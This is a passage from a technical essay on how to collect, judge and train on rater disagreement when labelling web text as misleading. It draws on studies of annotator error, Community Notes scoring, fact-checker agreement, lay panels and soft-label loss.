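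Disputed passages were also useful as training examples. A model trained on distributions from the certain subset alone scored 0.642 on uncertain passages, while one trained on both subsets scored 0.751. Adding the uncertain subset slightly lowered the score on certain passages, from 0.928 to 0.905. A scorer trained only on items that raters agreed on, such as the previews in MM-Misleading, may also do worse on disputed documents.

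AmbiFC's raters judged whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the claim is misleading, and a well-supported claim can still mislead. If the claim were "Burglaries rose 50 per cent" and the passage reported a rise from 4 to 6, every careful rater would answer "supporting". To apply this design to misleading text, a researcher would have to use the implied content as the claim, such as "Burglary has become a serious problem in the town". Raters would then probably split over the word "serious", as they did over "can" in the claim about Gibraltar's coins.

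### Looking for errors

One way to tell reasonable disagreement from error is to ask raters to explain their labels and then judge the explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for natural language inference, in which raters decide whether a hypothesis is true, false or undetermined given a premise. Four trained annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per item, and they explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether the explanation made sense in each of the 1,933 pairs of label and explanation, including their own, without being told who had written them.

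A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one example, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". In the second round the same annotator rejected this explanation, presumably because a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum. The label was therefore an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

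Before the second round, Krippendorff's alpha for the labels was 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that annotators had withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that a majority of the other annotators accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, since removing unpopular labels always increases agreement. But a good deal of variation remained after annotators had checked their own work, with items averaging 1.5 different labels, down from about 1.8.

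Annotators identified errors of their own in 37.6% of the items. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who gave it stood by it, so the share of labels that were errors was smaller, at 129 of 878 (about 15%). These errors would have been hard to find by looking for unpopular labels. When the researchers ranked labels by how few annotators had chosen them, only 42 of the top 100 were errors, so deleting rare labels as noise would have removed more labels that annotators still defended than labels they had given up. GPT-4, working from the explanations, did slightly better, with 46 errors in its top 100. There were 47 when labels were ranked by the other annotators' judgments.

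This method cannot detect a mistake that a rater still believes. It also cannot show whether a rater withdrew a label because it was wrong or because the other explanations were persuasive. Peer judges can catch more mistakes, but they can also reject a sound minority reading. The choice of judge matters most for the "neutral" label. Of the 153 explanations for that label that the writer or the other raters rejected, 92 were rejected only by the other raters.

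Misleading text adds a further problem, because raters can learn new facts from the explanations. A general reader might say that the burglary page is not misleading because burglaries rose by half. In the second round, this reader might see an informed rater's explanation that there were only two more burglaries, and withdraw the answer. The procedure would record an error, although the reader made no mistake given the information on the page. A developer would need the withdrawn answer to know how the page affects general readers. It therefore seems best to keep first-round answers permanently and to mark later answers as coming from people who had seen more evidence.

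Raters can also discuss their disagreements and correct only those that come from mistakes. Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, used this approach to build a collection of 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. Two experts marked every stretch of text that contained a fallacy and assigned it one of 20 types. They worked in five rounds of increasing size, and after each round they discussed their disagreements, corrected errors and lapses of attention, and left the remaining differences in the data.

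Discussion made less difference in later rounds, as the experts came to apply the guidelines in similar ways, but agreement after discussion stayed in about the same range. In the final dataset, it was 0.62 for finding the fallacies and 0.54 for classifying them, on gamma measures designed for overlapping stretches of text. This suggests that the experts had corrected most of the errors they could recognise and that the remaining disagreement was of a different kind.

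Cherry-picking had the lowest agreement of all 20 types, at 0.34, followed by vagueness at 0.37. Doubt and slogans had the highest, at 0.71. The figure for cherry-picking is based on only 94 marked passages, but it makes sense. Raters can recognise a slogan from the text alone, but to recognise cherry-picking they need some idea of the evidence the writer left out. The burglary page has the same difficulty, so raters may well disagree more about misleading text than about most other fallacies.

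The experts discussed only the places where their annotations diverged, so they would have missed any mistake that both had made. Discussion also relies on people to recognise their own mistakes, and the more persuasive expert may talk the other into "correcting" a reasonable judgment. With only two raters, the dataset can show that a passage is disputed but gives little idea of how a wider public would divide.

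The method is also labour-intensive, taking about 380 person-hours, or roughly 16 minutes for each short post. At that rate, the 460,000 web pages behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier would take about 120,000 hours, and web pages are usually much longer than posts. Discussion is therefore practical only for a small sample, which developers could perhaps use to check labels that took less work.

An easier check is to have the same rater label the same text twice. If raters often contradict themselves, some of the disagreement between them must come from that inconsistency. Researchers rarely measure this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

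They then ran a small experiment with crowd workers in the United States. It covered four tasks: identifying offensive language, classifying sentiment, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether an expression refers to something. Each task used 50 items that had divided raters in earlier datasets. Sixteen people completed all four tasks and repeated them two weeks later. They gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so the inconsistency was not due to a few careless people. Two different raters agreed 66.7% of the time, only slightly less often than raters agreed with their own earlier answers.

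A rater who departs from their usual answer to a yes-or-no question only 15% of the time will contradict themselves on about a quarter of the items they label twice, so an inconsistency rate of 25% does not mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong. If the rater gives their usual answer with probability p each time, the chance of giving the same answer twice is p² + (1 − p)², which is about 0.745 when p is 0.85. The items were also unusually contentious, so the rate would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

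Even so, a panel of ten would give rather unstable results at this level of inconsistency. We would expect two or three raters of the burglary page to change their answers if asked again, and the verdict share might move from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the page and the panel stayed the same. We should therefore not give much weight to small differences between two pages' verdict shares.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels would also show why people disagree. If each rater gives an item the same label every time but different raters give different labels, they probably have different perspectives. If raters also change their own labels, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. This idea is plausible, but the experiment did not support it. Two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these classifications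 had no significant relationship to agreement between raters or to each rater's consistency. However, the two researchers agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), so unreliable classifications may explain the result. With 16 raters, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Asking raters the same question twice can't detect a stable mistake, because someone who misunderstands the word "misleading" will misunderstand it again two weeks later. It also can't distinguish a lapse of attention from real ambivalence. An informed rater who considers the burglary page borderline might read it carefully both times and still answer yes the first time and no the second.

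Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each with one of seven functions, then repeated the exercise twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. This was one person using a scheme she designed, so it shows only that someone who knows the categories well can still label inconsistently. A rater of misleading text might similarly flag the same sentence each time but change their mind about what is wrong with it.

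### Several valid labels, or a clearer claim

Besides recording a distribution of labels, a dataset can keep reasonable disagreement by accepting any of several labels as correct. Helwe and colleagues do this in MAFALDA, a collection of 200 texts annotated for fallacies. One passage with two accepted labels argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. An annotator could call this false causality, on the grounds that one victory does not cause another, or an oversimplification of a real cause, since the earlier victory might help by making the candidate better known.

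"No fallacy" can also be one of the accepted labels, if there is at least one other. The passage is then optional, so a model is right if it gives one of the accepted fallacy labels and isn't penalised if it gives none. The scheme works well when there are many categories and several are defensible, but it is less useful for a yes-or-no label. If both "misleading" and "not misleading" were accepted for the burglary page, every model would pass. The scheme also treats all accepted labels equally, so a page that one rater in ten called misleading would look the same as a page that nine in ten did. Nor does it identify errors, since someone has to decide which labels are acceptable before they enter the set.

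Staliūnaitė and Vlachos instead rewrite the claim until raters agree on it. They argue that soft labels are hard to interpret and that explaining the ambiguity is more useful. They took claims from AmbiFC, mostly ones with highly divided labels, and asked crowd workers to revise each so that the evidence clearly supported it. Another worker then judged the revised claim and, if it was still unclear, revised it again. After three unsuccessful revisions, the researchers replaced the claim with a statement that the evidence does not settle the matter.

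One original claim was that the king of Cambodia has power. According to the evidence, the king has no political power under the constitution, but Norodom Sihanouk's word had often carried influence. The revised claim was that the king "has no political power, but has had influence". The revision shows that raters had been divided over the meaning of "power". About half the claims needed only one revision. The finished dataset has 1,501 items, of which 762 are ambiguous claims that workers clarified.

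The researchers also trained a small language model to write such revisions. On a sample of 50 test items, human judges accepted 72% of the model's revisions and 82% of those written by people. Automatic measures of text similarity were no use for evaluating the revisions, because leaving every claim unchanged scored higher, even though the judges accepted unchanged claims only 27% of the time.

For the burglary page, a revision might read "Burglaries rose by half, from 4 to 6". This is more informative than a verdict share of 0.4, but writing it requires the counts, which someone scoring a web corpus usually won't have. The method also keeps only a reading that the evidence supports, so the record would lose the reading that misled people, that burglary has become a serious problem, and the number of people who adopted it. A dataset could keep both by listing each reading with the share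 of each audience group that took it from the page. The entry for "serious problem" would show four of the five general readers and none of the informed ones.

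## The argument that disagreement is signal, and the objection from truth

Raters still disagree about misleading text after researchers have removed the mistakes they can find, and someone has to decide whether that disagreement is worth storing. The argument for storing it has four premises:

1. Whether a text misleads depends on what its readers infer from it.
2. Readers with different backgrounds infer different things, in stable ways.
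3. A majority label erases those differences.
4. Whoever scores a corpus can use them.

Therefore, the dataset should keep the distribution of judgments.

The fourth premise is practical and depends on what a developer has to decide about each document. The first three are claims about readers and labels, and each faces a serious objection.

### Whose reading counts

Almost any sentence will lead somebody to a false conclusion. A reader might infer from "burglaries rose 50 per cent" that the police are on strike, but we wouldn't call the page misleading for that reason. A critic of the first premise could say that a text means what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, or what its author meant by it, and that stray readings are facts about the readers. Valette (2024) suggests a version of this objection from corpus linguistics in *What Does Perspectivism Mean*. He argues that a text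 comes from a particular social and cultural setting and contains rules for its own interpretation, which depend partly on the texts around it. Raters who see an isolated extract lack those clues, so they may read it in ways that the text as published would rule out.

What the author meant matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change what readers come away believing. The reasonable reader is a better standard, but there is often more than one. A resident who knows that the town has few burglaries and a newcomer who doesn't can both read the page attentively and form different beliefs. Picking one of them as *the* reasonable reader means deciding which audience matters, so a dataset that stores both readings leaves that decision open.

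The objection is right about rare readings. With a large enough panel, a developer can see that only 1 reader in 100 draws a conclusion and ignore it without deciding whether it is reasonable. A panel of ten is too small for this, because a reading that 1% of the public would adopt has about a 10% chance of appearing, and would then look like the view of a tenth of readers.

Valette's point about context also suggests showing raters the page as readers would see it, with its headline, date and publisher. Raters seem to want this. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, in which over half wanted more context on confusing tasks and over two-thirds thought it would help to know what the labels were for.

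### Party loyalty

The second premise requires that raters differ in what they infer, but their verdicts could differ for other reasons. Suppose the burglary page blamed the mayor. Her supporters might call it misleading and her opponents might call it fair, even if both groups inferred the same thing from it. The split would be stable and predictable, but it would reveal nothing about how the page misleads.

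There is good evidence that political identity splits raters in predictable ways. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) trained a classifier on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. It predicts which groups will rate a new image more favourably, and along which social or political lines they will divide. This supports the claim that differences between groups are stable. But the ratings record how favourably people responded to an image, and people could respond differently while agreeing on what it shows. Sirotkina treats such differences as genuine differences in evaluation, which is reasonable for sentiment. A rater who calls a text misleading, however, is making a claim about evidence, and the rater's feelings about the text's subject have no bearing on whether that claim is true.

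The wording of the question probably affects how much raters' loyalties influence their answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to say that a rule had been broken than that the relevant features were present. "Is this misleading?" is closer to the dress-code question, because answering yes accuses the writer. Asking readers what they concluded about burglary is closer to the factual question, although committed partisans might still misreport their beliefs to help their side.

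Loyalty can also change what a reader actually concludes. If the mayor's opponents are quicker than her supporters to decide that burglary has become a serious problem, the page misleads more of them, and the misled share should include those readers. Although loyalty contaminates the verdict share, it is one of the reasons audiences differ in the misled share.

Many stable differences have nothing to do with politics. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan image labellers who seemed to make errors because some English words and their Spanish translations cover slightly different sets of objects. They also warn against assuming that demographic groups will explain most disagreement. In one hate speech task, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each modelled separately, were poor predictors of how raters would differ. The second premise therefore holds for some backgrounds and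 some tasks, and researchers have to find out which. For the burglary page, knowledge of the town seems much more likely than age or gender to explain disagreement.

### The Community Notes algorithm

The social media platform X discounts partisan agreement in its Community Notes system, where contributors write notes that add context to posts and other contributors rate them. X displays a note when contributors who have previously held different viewpoints broadly agree that it is helpful (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*).

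To find such notes, the algorithm predicts the rating that each rater u gives each note n:

predicted rating = μ + b(u) + b(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the mean of all ratings. The rater term b(u) is higher for people who rate most notes generously, and the note term b(n) is higher for notes that people of all viewpoints rate well. The viewpoint factors f(u) and f(n) place raters and notes on a scale from negative to positive, so their product raises the predicted rating when the two factors have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings, inferring viewpoints from which raters tend to agree. It then scores the note by b(n), which leaves out any approval that a shared viewpoint can explain.

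Suppose a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, the general mean is 0.5, and every rater term is 0. Each rater has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Ten people rate each of two notes:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with viewpoint +1 | 8 of 8 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful |
| Raters with viewpoint −1 | 0 of 2 say helpful | 4 of 5 say helpful |
| Share who say helpful | 0.8 | 0.8 |
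| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating from +1 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from −1 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8 |

The two notes have the same share of helpful ratings, but viewpoint explains all the support for note A. If the platform required a note term above 0.2, it would display only note B. Another eighty raters with viewpoint +1 would bring note A's share of helpful ratings close to 1 without raising its note term.

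Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether the post is misleading. A note on a misleading post may fail because it is badly written or cites a newspaper that one side distrusts. Chuai and colleagues point out that the system displays only a small proportion of proposed notes, and that its reliance on agreement across viewpoints may hide helpful notes that divide people. The absence of a displayed note is therefore weak evidence that a post is not misleading.

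A developer could apply the same formula to raters' answers about whether documents are misleading, with each document in place of a note. But the viewpoint factor could reflect any stable division among the raters, including a difference in knowledge. Suppose the ten raters of the burglary page had often judged pages about the town and had usually split into informed and general readers. The algorithm might give the informed raters a viewpoint of +1 and the general readers −1. Four of the five informed raters said that the burglary page was misleading, and none of the general readers did. With an overall mean of 0.4, a document factor of 0.4 and a document term of 0, the formula would predict 0.8 for informed raters and 0 for general readers, exactly matching the share of each group that called the page misleading. The algorithm would then discount the informed raters' warning as if it were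 partisan. Before using this method, a developer should check that the viewpoint factor reflects politics rather than knowledge.

### Fact-checkers and lay panels

The third premise is true by arithmetic, since a majority label of "not misleading" looks the same whether the vote was six to four or unanimous. The loss also affects some groups of raters more than others. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which aggregated labels agreed disproportionately with white raters. They also point out that if researchers treat the average label as the truth, a rater who knows more than the others will look biased.

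A critic can accept all this and still argue that the erased differences don't matter. If trained fact-checkers can establish whether a text misleads, polling untrained readers may show little more than how many of them were wrong.

Fact-checkers agree well on clear cases and less well on ambiguous ones. Lim (2018) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker rated statements by 2016 presidential candidates. According to *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), only 10% of the statements had been checked by both organisations, which agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in the ambiguous range. *Appendix C* (2023) to the same article gives Lim's sample as 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, with 77 statements in common.

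An earlier draft of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings", which led to headlines about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what was true. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, showed that this was wrong. No statement was rated entirely true by one organisation and entirely false by the other. Lim had divided each five-point scale into two halves, which turned neighbouring ratings near the middle into opposites. This happened in at least seven of the 14 cases, including four that PolitiFact rated "Mostly False" and the Post gave "Two Pinocchios" out of a possible four.

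*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) followed up Lim's work with statements Donald Trump made during his first presidency. PolitiFact had rated 513 of them half true or worse, and 77.4% of these also appeared in the Washington Post's database of his false and misleading claims. Of the 64 that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, only one did. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the two organisations almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false. However, the database included no statements that the Post had judged true, so a statement missing from it might be one the Post never checked.

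The organisations agreed much less on how bad a statement was, with a correlation of 0.45 across 109 statements. The Post supplied only ratings of two to four Pinocchios, which probably lowered this figure. But the pattern matches Lim's. Agreement was nearly perfect for statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", its worst rating, while half-truths received Pinocchios almost at random. For example, Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection. He had won one in his own name, for donating land in New York State on which he had not built a golf course. PolitiFact rated the claim half true, and the Post gave it four Pinocchios.

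Markowitz and colleagues describe PolitiFact's "half true" as a partially accurate statement with key omissions. The burglary page's claim is entirely accurate but has a key omission, so it would probably fall near that rating. Fact-checkers therefore seem to agree least about the kind of text a corpus scorer would most need their help with.

Lee and colleagues themselves found more agreement in a much larger sample. They searched 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between 2016 and 2022, for claims that both had checked. Of 749 matching claims, 521 (69.6%) had identical ratings. The researchers examined the other 228 by hand and found only one real contradiction. They attributed 98 of the mismatches to differences between the rating scales, 59 to differences in focus and 57 to claims that were similar but not the same.

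Some of the differences they set aside would be worth keeping in a dataset of misleading text. One of the 59 differences in focus concerned a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Snopes and PolitiFact both knew that salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim false, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because a 2022 spending bill had increased the members' office budgets. They agreed on the facts but disagreed about how far the budget increase justified the claim.

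Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, compared professional fact-checkers with lay readers. Facebook gave the researchers a set of articles, chosen mainly because they concerned politics or health, had spread widely, or had been flagged by Facebook's own models as likely to be false or misleading. Three professionals researched 207 of these, spending up to half an hour on each. The lay readers, 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, each saw the headline and opening of 20 articles and did no research. Everyone rated the articles on seven questions related to accuracy and classified them as true, misleading, false or "can't tell". The researchers averaged the seven ratings.

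The professionals often disagreed. The mean correlation between their average ratings was 0.62, and 0.56 for political articles. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had discussed a trial batch of 20 articles with the fact-checkers and found that their disagreements were reasoned. A second group of four journalists rated the same articles and agreed with one another about as well, with a mean correlation of 0.67.

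Small panels with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans did surprisingly well. When raters could see who had published the article, the average rating from eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the correlation of 0.62 between the fact-checkers themselves. Without the publisher's name, twelve raters reached 0.57. With 22 raters and the publisher's name, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than 0.62.

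This comparison makes the lay panels look somewhat better than they were, because the 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the panels were compared with the average of all three. An average is easier to match because the fact-checkers' individual differences partly cancel out. If the three sets of ratings were equally spread, correlations of 0.58 and 0.66 with the average would correspond to about 0.50 and 0.57 with a single fact-checker. The panels therefore come close to matching a professional but fall slightly short.

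Lay raters also did worse on the articles that divided the fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues used the ratings of 26 lay people to separate articles that most of the fact-checkers had called true from the rest. Given one article of each kind, the panel rated the true one higher 90% to 92% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but only 74% to 78% of the time when they had not. Disagreement among fact-checkers may therefore show which articles are hard for everyone, and a dataset with one fact-checker's verdict per article would lose this information. Allen and colleagues warn against using a single fact-checker's ratings as "ground truth" for training a model.

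In the same data, a panel of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than a panel of Republicans did, even on non-political articles. Party loyalty can't easily explain the gap on those articles, although differing trust in the mainstream press might. Nevertheless, an all-Democrat panel did not do significantly better than a balanced one of the same size. Allen and colleagues suggest that partisan biases are likely to cancel out in a balanced panel. This works only if the two biases are about equal, and the researchers caution that where one group is much larger, a majority could certify untruths about a minority. Averaging the answers also hides how the parties differed, so researchers should keep the separate answers even if they publish the average.

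Other research on lay panels is divided. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review the evidence in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* and find it favourable. But Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Moderating with the Mob* that ordinary users cannot effectively identify false and misleading news in real time, compared with professional fact-checkers. Timing may explain some of the difference, because less evidence is available when a story has just appeared.

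The wisdom of crowds also has a weakness with misleading text. In the classic example of crowd wisdom, people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of their guesses was close to the truth. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, observes that an ox "does not benefit from obscuring its weight". Writers of misleading text, however, often benefit from obscuring the facts. If they push most readers towards the same false belief, the readers' errors will not cancel out, however many people a researcher asks.

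This is a good reason to have experts establish the evidence. A fact-checker can find the burglary counts, which general readers could not establish by voting. But because the fact-checker knows the counts, researchers still need other readers to show what the page conveys to everyone else.

Experts are also limited in how much text they can label. Allen and colleagues paid about $0.90 per article for a panel of ten lay raters. At that rate, labelling a sample as large as FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 pages would cost roughly $414,000. A fact-checker who spent half an hour on each page would need 230,000 hours. The number of active fact-checking projects worldwide has also fallen, from 464 in 2024 to 437 in Ryan's (2026) count for the Duke Reporters' Lab.

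### What a text conveys and what is true

Perspectivists say that conflicting judgments can both be valid, and critics worry that this makes truth a matter of opinion. Valette compares the view to the postmodern assumption that there are many truths, all equal, which he links to post-truth politics and pseudoscience. He grants that perspectivists claim to offer several interpretations rather than alternative scientific truths. But he objects to how they talk about truth, particularly Aroyo and Welty's claim that crowd judgments embody a "new theory of truth". He says that only the first of the seven myths their paper attacks concerns truth, and that the other six are about method.

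The charge of relativism is much weaker if we separate what a text conveys from what is true. The burglary page conveys different things to different readers, and a dataset can record them all, but the counts show how many burglaries took place. If a general reader concludes that there were dozens more than before, the dataset should record that belief even though it is wrong. The misled share depends on there being a fact of the matter, because if every belief about burglary were equally true, no conclusion could be unsupported and nobody could be misled.

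Sirotkina similarly considers a single label appropriate for factual tasks, such as recording whether a bill passed, and a distribution appropriate for evaluative ones, such as judging tone. She adds that strong perspectivism is compatible with factual tasks having a ground truth. Labelling text as misleading has elements of both kinds of task, because it compares readers' conclusions, which call for a distribution, with evidence that usually calls for a single answer.

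Valette's main criticism is that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". He argues that honest raters' labels describe their own psychology, not the text. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the verdict share to measure how misleading a text is. All ten raters could sincerely call the burglary page fair even though it leaves out the counts. The criticism is much weaker against the misled share, because there the researcher wants to know what readers sincerely believe and checks separately whether the evidence supports it.

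Valette then argues that researchers who want to measure sincere reactions need to know whether raters were tired, hungry or worried, or had been working for hours. Labelling is usually repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and he suggests that some of the variation that perspectivists value may be an effect of arduous working conditions. This directly challenges the second premise, since a difference caused by tiredness isn't evidence about a rater's background. His paper is a short position piece and has no data on the size of the effect. But the idea is plausible, given how often raters contradict their own earlier answers, and it would be easy to test. Researchers could record when each rater started work and how many items they had already labelled, then check whether disagreement grows over a session.

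He also objects on ethical grounds. Perspectivists say that averaging silences minority raters, but in his view they leave the raters' working conditions unchanged and make discrimination measurable without fighting it. It is true that keeping each rater's answer doesn't raise the rater's pay. That is a reason to improve working conditions, but it doesn't show that researchers should discard the answers.

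Valette proposes relying less on labelling. Researchers would build a corpus carefully, recording each text's author, genre and type of discourse, and make broader judgments in place of many small ones. For hate speech, they could collect everything posted by a habitually hateful author instead of labelling individual posts. The closest equivalent for misleading text would be to score whole publishers. Allen and colleagues reject that approach for news because article quality varies too much within a single outlet. A careful local newspaper could easily publish the burglary page. Information about authors and genres would still be valuable because it would give raters context they often lack, but it can't show what readers concluded.

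Meaning and truth are harder to separate when people dispute the evidence itself. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 comparison by Marietta and others, in which fact-checking organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. On a question like the effects of the debt, researchers may have no agreed evidence to compare readers' conclusions with.

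Suppose the police recorded 4 burglaries and then 6, but a survey of residents suggested that the real number had stayed the same and that more victims had reported the crime. A reader who concluded that burglary had risen slightly would be right according to the police records and misled according to the survey. Researchers could calculate the share of readers misled according to each source and publish both figures. This keeps the dispute visible, but someone still has to decide which sources to include. If researchers accepted separate evidence from every side, nobody could be wrong by their own side's standard, and the charge of relativism would be justified.

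People who accept the same evidence can also disagree about how much evidence a conclusion needs. One judge may think two extra burglaries are enough to support the belief that the town is becoming less safe, while another may point out that a rise this small could easily be chance. They agree on what the page conveys and on the burglary counts, so neither more readers nor more fact-checking would settle the matter. A dataset can record the judges' answers too, if it keeps them in a separate column from the readers' conclusions.

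## Soft labels: collecting, learning and evaluating a distribution

A developer who wants to keep rater disagreement has to estimate how raters split on each page, train a model to predict the split for new pages, and check the predictions. The simplest target is a soft label, which for the burglary page is 0.4 misleading and 0.6 not misleading. The same methods work for the misled share if researchers record whether each reader drew the unsupported conclusion, rather than whether the reader judged the page misleading.

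### Collecting the judgments

Researchers usually ask several raters for one answer each and count the answers. They can also ask each rater how sure they are and average the replies. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, did this for posts on X about the war in Ukraine. Six computer science students compared each post with a claim that fact-checkers had already debunked. They labelled the post "misinfo", "debunk" or "other" and gave their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers later merged "debunk" with "other" and turned a confidence of C into a probability for the chosen label:

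P = 1/2 + 1/2 × (C − 1)/4

A confidence of 1 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.75, and 5 becomes 1. Two-thirds of the posts had only one rater, so most of the soft labels came from one person's stated confidence.

This saves a lot of work if raters are unsure. Suppose everyone who read the burglary page thought there was a 40% chance that it was misleading. One rater would then give the same soft label as ten. But if four raters were certain it was misleading and six were certain it wasn't, their stated probabilities would all be ones and zeros, so the researcher would learn no more than from counting votes. The burglary page is probably closer to the second case, because general readers don't know that it has left anything out. The conversion also assumes that a rater who answers 3 out of 5 is 75% sure, and raters may not use the scale that way.

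Researchers also have to choose between a yes-or-no question and a graded scale. With a scale, a developer can decide later how severe a page must be to count as misleading. Developers should keep the whole distribution of ratings, since a mean can hide disagreement between raters. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four raters judged on a scale from −5 to 5 whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" were paraphrases. Their ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5, with a mean of 1.25.

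A distribution over many points has the drawback of needing more raters. Four people can use at most four of the 11 points on this scale, so at least seven will be empty even if a larger panel would have used them all. For small panels, a yes-or-no question is probably better.

### How many raters, and how many pages

If n raters are a random sample from an audience, and a share p of that audience would answer yes, the standard error of the observed share is

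√(p(1 − p)/n)

When a share of 0.4 of raters call a page misleading, the standard error of that share is about 0.15 with 10 raters and 0.05 with 100. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.7 with 10 raters and from 0.3 to 0.5 with 100. Ten raters are therefore too few to show whether most of the audience would call the page misleading. Halving the error takes four times as many raters.

Fixing the number of raters from each audience group reduces the standard error, because chance no longer determines how many raters come from each group. If 80% of informed readers and no general readers would answer yes, a panel with five of each has a standard error of about 0.09.

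With a fixed budget, more raters per page means fewer pages. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how many items and how many raters per item researchers need to compare two models reproducibly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they calibrated a simulator against five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. For every dataset, at least one metric gave reliable results with no more than 1,000 judgments in total. The smallest total that gave reliable results almost always involved more than ten raters per item, whereas test sets typically have one to five. Larger panels helped most with metrics sensitive to the whole distribution of answers.

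Comparing two models reliably can take more than a thousand judgments. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues found in simulations that even with 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item when the metric was mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's predictions and the human answers. Models that perform similarly take more judgments to tell apart. Adding raters was the better use of the budget for mean absolute error, but adding items was better for a metric that counts how often one model beats the other.

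These estimates may be too low, because the same person usually rates many items. A lenient rater shifts all of them in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out as they would if each item had new raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account and found that the budget had to increase. With mean absolute error as the metric, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset on chatbot safety, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset.

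*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for studies that rank systems. Studies with one rating for each of n documents gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings for each of n/2 documents. The data included only three ratings per item, so the paper could not test large panels. But the result makes sense, since a ranking depends on averages over many documents and doesn't require the accurate estimate for a single document that a developer needs to tell whether the burglary page's share is 0.4 or 0.1.

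### Training on shares

Suppose a model gives a probability q that a page is misleading, and a share p of raters said that it was. The cross-entropy loss is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

For the burglary page, p is 0.4. Setting the derivative −0.4/q + 0.6/(1 − q) to zero gives q = 0.4, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the raters' share. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.67 at q = 0.4, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.98 at q = 0.1.

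If the developer trains on the majority label instead, p becomes 0 and the loss becomes −log(1 − q). The loss keeps falling as q approaches 0, so training pushes the model towards certainty that the page isn't misleading, just as it would if all ten raters had said no.

Developers don't have to calculate the shares first. They can use Basile and colleagues' method of adding the page to the training set once for each rater's answer. The average loss over the ten copies is

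(4/10)(−log q) + (6/10)(−log(1 − q))

which is the same formula with the same lowest point. The two methods differ only if pages have different numbers of raters. A page with 20 raters would then count ten times as much as a page with 2, unless the developer divided the weight of each answer by the number of raters.

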